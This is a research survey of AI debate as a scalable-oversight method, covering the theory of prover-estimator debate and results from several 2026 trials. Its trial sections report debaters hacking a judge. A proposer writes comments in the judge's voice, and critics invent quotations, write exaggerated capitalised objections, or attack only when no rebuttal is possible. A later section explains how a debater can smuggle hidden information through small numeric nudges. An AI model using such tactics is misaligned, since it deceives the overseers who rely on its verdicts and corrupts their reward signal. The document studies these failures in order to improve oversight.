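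*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a less technical account of their method, posted on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied there that she was impressed by the technical work, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, asked why, and Barnes answered that she had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can keep out false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out honest ones. In her view, the new rules don't solve the examples from her original report.

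Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes's objection also applies to the 2026 rules, which cover the same class of problems. The rules are simpler and have stronger guarantees, but they still don't allow the delicate arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects. Stability is also one of the assumptions in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that have no evidence yet.

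Barnes points out that stability rules out any argument in which errors build up, including a proof that needs all its steps. Splitting a proof into 20 steps, all of them necessary, gives a ρ of 20 whether or not the proof is correct. Li and colleagues defend the restriction, saying that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

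This is a good reply when each judgement has a few per cent chance of being wrong, because an argument with twenty such steps can easily contain an error. It is less convincing for mathematics, where each step can be close to certain. A mathematician could use a proof checker, or doubly-efficient debate if the proof is short enough to write out. The hardest cases are arguments that are delicate, too long to write out and impossible to formalise, such as a long chain of engineering decisions.

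Barnes would like rules that distinguish arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was from arguments in which they wouldn't. A proof that a primality test works may be long and delicate, but mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would know where to look for an error. Limits on sensitivity reject this proof along with obfuscated arguments.

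She also sees some hope that the problem will be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims, and most things that debaters know may have a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in her trials might have done better by drawing on more independent lines of evidence. But she says a likely exception is an AI system that has learned to translate a language without any example translations. It might translate well but have no compact argument that a particular translation is right.

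### Evidence that only looks independent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making a delicate argument stable by supporting each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three pieces of evidence each point to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time when they are independent, but only 90 per cent when they all come from the same source. The number of pieces needed for each judgement grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

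The debate rules provide no way to check whether the evidence is independent, and a mistake about independence affects safety as well as usefulness. Suppose all 66 papers rely on the same faulty data and the judge can't tell. The argument has a low ρ and every paper Bob picks passes, but the conclusion may be false. Repeating the debate wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time. Someone has to know where the evidence came from, or the debaters have to argue about that too.

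Judges can also share a bias. Irving (2025) notes in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate. A reader of the forum post asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that safety depends on whether people would reach a safe result by checking every branch of the argument, and on whether debate would lead to the same result. A shared bias can make the first condition fail before debate begins. He gave the example of AI systems that do safety research, since people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

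Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving said that prover-estimator debate assumes the two have similar knowledge and computing power. Developers could use copies of the same model and let Bob see Alice's reasoning, but a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't rebut. The 2026 rules depend less on this assumption, because Bob can pick subquestions without knowing any of the answers.

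Experiments are needed to find out how often people can find independent evidence. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters, not the judge, can see the book. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

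## What trials of debate have found

Most experiments with AI debaters have tested simpler rules than those above. One model gives an answer, another criticises it, and the judge reads the whole exchange before ruling on the answer. The debaters don't have to split claims, and no single leaf decides the result. If the judge does better with the critic than without, the experiment shows that an opponent helps, but not that splitting helps or that a judge could safely skip most of the argument. Of the debate experiments described here, only Guan and Hou's made a debater split claims until a judge ruled on a leaf.

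### Debates between models not trained to debate

Trials in 2023 and 2024 usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate beat consultancy, though Michael and colleagues found this with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters supplying quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters on the passage questions and reported that judges became more accurate. In many of these trials, researchers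 told the AI which answer to defend. A consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time misleads a trusting judge half the time, which makes debate look good by comparison.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako removed both features by letting judges see the whole task and debaters choose their own positions. GPT-5-nano judged the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on programming problems and ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The 16 conditions varied the models, the type of task, the number of proposed answers (one or two), and whether debaters used their first attempt at each speech or the best of four. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the answers, without any speeches, were at least as accurate.

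Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both answers were wrong. On the programming problems with two GPT-5 debaters, the judge handled such cases correctly 11 per cent of the time after a debate and 62 per cent after consultancy. It could have rejected both answers, but after seeing two confident debaters meet each other's objections, it tended to conclude that one of them was right. Debate beat consultancy only on ARC-AGI, where picking the best of four speeches raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent under debate and lowered it from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent under consultancy.

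In May, with Naman Goyal, they reported better results from a different format. A proposer writes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, both may then speak again, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, later added mathematics questions. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 61 per cent of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 61 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

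| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
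| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the eight rows. In one of those five, gpt-oss on maths, debate did no better than showing the judge only the answer, and it beat consultancy because consultancy made the judge worse. Compared with showing only the answer, debate gained about 0.05 or more in four rows and made little difference or did harm in the other four.

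The update attributes the pattern to a capability threshold above which a judge benefits from debate. Capability here can't simply mean skill at the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 per cent of the coding problems and gained nothing. In the original five pairings (the logic and code rows), Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that gained, the judge had done its own checking in 78 to 100 per cent of its correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation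 is still a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of the relevant answers it recognised) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap arises because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. That worked because this critic was free to agree and had no reason to mislead. A commenter objected that the set-up was closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate, and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. Their result is therefore good evidence that a competent second opinion helps, but weak evidence about what happens when the critic is rewarded for winning.

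### Debaters that adapt to the judge

A system trained through debate adapts to whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. When a debater wins by exploiting those mistakes rather than by being right, researchers call it judge hacking.

In July 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this pressure without training anything. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the exchanges. The researchers then calculated which answer would emerge if the proposer made n attempts and kept the one the judge liked best. In a pool of N answers, the one ranked r from the bottom emerges with probability:

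(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 answers, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen in one attempt and an 18 per cent chance in ten. More attempts therefore make that answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

Without a critic, more attempts at programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct answers, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI puzzles. On proofs in Lean, a critic helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy while increasing the judge's approval. The gains on programming and ARC-AGI were larger than those from giving the proposer a longer thinking budget, so extra text doesn't explain them. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference.

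Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. At Google DeepMind, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. It solved competition mathematics problems as Alice and wrote a short critique of each solution as Bob. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. For example, if six of the eight votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

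When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice didn't learn to write such comments, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

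Peak accuracy rose only a little, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs with no length limit, his long critiques won almost every debate and ruined Alice's training. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think judge hacking is likely without some such restriction. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

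In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they tolerate some dishonesty from Bob. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob can argue his case whatever the facts, like a lawyer, as long as his attacks make Alice more accurate. They were still unhappy with the transcripts, in which Bob wrote in capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

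Kenton and colleagues describe another reinforcement-learning experiment, from July of the same summer, as a similar set-up in which the proposer's answers became more accurate while judge hacking got worse. The experimenters trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems that it could mostly solve already, cutting its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. The critic learned to argue against every proposal, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In debates with two critiques, the critic sometimes called the answer correct at first and attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, presumably because a right answer kept a somewhat better chance than a wrong one, but the judge's verdicts would have been a poor guide to which answers to trust.

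The trials also gave conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. An ordinary prompted critic was enough in Arcadia's experiment, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. One likely reason is that selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, whereas a model in training can find new tricks, including ones that work on a critic that never changes. Arcadia's researchers also suspect that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

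### Whether longer debates help

In the May study, rebuttals added nothing. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. But in the July selection study, rebuttals raised accuracy on two of three kinds of task, and longer debates were harder to hack.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether the judge labelled a given answer correctly, while Arcadia tested which answer would win if the proposer could choose among many. Choosing among many answers favours the few that the judge overrates most, so a rebuttal that changes one verdict in fifty could matter a great deal if it changes the verdicts on those answers.

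The judges differed too. Arcadia's judge gave its verdict as a single token, without reasoning first, and its debaters also had no hidden reasoning. Its critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge less likely to accept the real one. A rebuttal can help the judge tell the false objections from the real one. The critics in May reasoned before taking a position and could agree with the proposer, so they probably left less for a rebuttal to correct.

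DeepMind's experiment supports the explanation based on the judge. With the ordinary judge, letting Alice reply to Bob did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, debate with a reply was more robust than debate without one, and both were more robust than no debate. Training with the weak judge and a reply nearly matched the accuracy of training with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Bob also behaved worse under the weak judge, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the question, so a reply had more to correct.

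One experiment could settle this. It would use the same questions and debaters throughout, with a judge that reasons in half the runs and selection pressure in half. It would still test only the effect of length, because a "deeper" debate in all of these trials has more speeches about the same whole answer. In recursive debate, each further level narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, and we can't tell from the results on rebuttals whether that helps.

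### Trials that split the work

Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator rules on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover, which splits claims into parts, and the estimator, which assigns probabilities to the parts, were small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At the bottom of each tree of claims, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the remaining claim by majority vote. These judges were far more capable than the debaters, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters.

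Training achieved very little. The estimator was meant to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent, and in the transcript that Guan and Hou print, the estimator's probabilities stay near 50 per cent at every level. Its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no upward trend. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and its reward remained mostly negative.

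In the abstract, Guan and Hou conclude that the agents settled into strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method. The evidence for this is weak. The prover barely changed during training. Runs lasted at most 100 rounds with an update every five, which gave the smallest model 20 updates. It seems more likely that the prover never learned than that it learned a bad strategy. The trees were also shallow, and the researchers didn't plant any hidden errors, so the trial doesn't test whether the rules prevent obfuscated arguments. It does show that a reward based on how a model splits a claim means little unless the model can split claims coherently.

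DeepMind's researchers tested a small part of the idea by asking Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps, without an opponent. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still read every step and ruled on the final answer, so the test did not provide the benefit of checking only one step.

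Ruling on the final answer creates another problem when Bob finds a real mistake in, say, the fourth step of Alice's solution. Under recursive debate Bob would then win, but in these trials Alice still wins if her final answer is right. The judge can no longer trust her reasoning and has to work out the answer independently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than confirming one mistake and removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

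In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report that debate helped little or not at all in detecting deliberately flawed research. Splitting the review into many narrow investigations improved AUROC by about 0.09 over a lone judge, but the difference was small enough to be noise. AUROC is roughly the chance of rating a flawed project as more suspicious than a sound one.

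### Where the judge goes wrong

The theory usually assumes that the judge is reliable on small questions. The trials give several reasons to doubt this, and some of the judge's errors would remain even if the hard question were split perfectly into subquestions.

Judges in these trials leaned one way before hearing any arguments, though none of the trials isolated confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. In the May study, when the judges saw no speeches, Qwen and Gemini accepted too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones. Debate therefore helped Qwen and Gemini mostly by exposing wrong answers, and Opus 4.5 mostly by defending right ones. To test for confirmation bias directly, researchers could ask the judge for a verdict before and after the debate, then compare how often good arguments changed a mistaken verdict and how often bad ones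 changed a correct one.

Judges and debaters from the same family of models may also share blind spots. The May study only paired models from the same family, so a critic could have missed the same errors as its judge. Commenters raised this concern, but they also noted that a model might find arguments from its own family easier to follow.

A debater can also win with true evidence chosen to give the judge a false belief about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly shows that it is, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge gives the right verdict, but may then blame the maintenance crew for damage that a flood caused. The opponent has little reason to object, because the cause wasn't in dispute.

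They analyse this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice gives a probability for each step and Bob may challenge one that is too far off. Small inaccuracies have to be allowed, since both sides are estimating. Alice can use that tolerance to nudge every figure up if one hidden fact is true and down if it is false. When the nudges are small, the amount that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to:

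Δ² × T

where Δ is the size of the nudge and T is the number of steps. Halving the nudge makes each step harder to challenge, and four times as many steps make up for it. In a long debate, Alice can therefore convey a lot without ever making an error large enough to lose.

Holland and colleagues suggest also letting Bob challenge the average error over the last N steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not deliberate nudges, so the limit can be stricter by a factor of √N. Over 100 steps, Bob could catch a steady bias a tenth as large as before, though the judge has to do more work to confirm it. The rule catches only a steady bias in numbers, so it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts about a bridge to mention. The analysis also measures what a transcript conveys, without testing whether it misleads any person or model.

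A judge may know exactly what to check and still make a mistake when checking it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in its model of a person who questions a single AI system. In this model, the person accepts a claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails.

Suppose each check would miss a false claim half the time even if the person did it perfectly, and the person makes a mistake in 2 per cent of checks. A false claim then passes each check at most 52 per cent of the time. If these figures hold at every step whatever came before, the results are:

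| Number of checks | Most often a false claim is accepted | Least often a true claim is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |

The trade-off is the same as in claim-by-claim fact-checking, but if the person has a fixed amount of time, more checks also leave less time for each, and the error rate may rise above 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which splitting is still worthwhile. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can redo the multiplication or carry out five short random tests. With the same total effort, the five tests meet their error targets and the full multiplication doesn't. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed how demanding each task would be and haven't measured it with people.

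### Testing a check on known errors

Testing whether a decomposed check works requires answers whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws*, published in 2025, provides five datasets for this purpose. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific error. The correct solutions matter as much as the flawed ones, because without them a check that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

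To separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of splitting, the same judge needs to work under four conditions:

| | Judge sees the whole answer | Judge sees one leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Answer alone | Leaf chosen at random |
| With an opponent | Answer and a critique | Leaf chosen by the opponent |

Most of the 2026 trials compared only the two conditions in the left-hand column, sometimes with consultancy as well. Any benefit from recursive debate should appear in the right-hand column. If the leaf the opponent picks exposes errors no more often than a random leaf, the opponent doesn't know where the errors are, as happens with an obfuscated argument. If the judge does badly with both leaves but well with the whole answer, the split has probably separated facts that the judge needed to see together.

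Researchers can also use the experts' marks to tell whether a check rejected a flawed answer for the right reason. A judge who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step is right by luck, and an opponent who learns that such objections win will keep making them. Researchers should therefore count how often the debate ends at the marked error, as well as how often the verdict is correct.

A trial with few test cases gives only a rough estimate of how often a check misses flawed answers. If a check misses 2 of 25, its measured miss rate is 8 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent. With 20 misses in 250, the range narrows to about 5 to 12 per cent.

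Measuring judges' accuracy also requires a correct answer key. While preparing their February study, Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 programming problems in BigCodeBench had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Before they repaired these problems, a judge could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The repairs raised judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Debates had helped reveal the faults, because models that disagreed about an answer had often read an unclear question in two different ways.

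Errors that an expert marks in an existing solution may be easier to find than those a trained debater would hide. In a stricter test, one model is rewarded for writing arguments for false answers that get past the check, and only the researchers know the true answers. They also need to repeat the test throughout training. DeepMind's judge was reliable at first but became less so as Alice learned its weaknesses, and the researchers could tell only by checking against the true answers that her rising reward no longer reflected better work.
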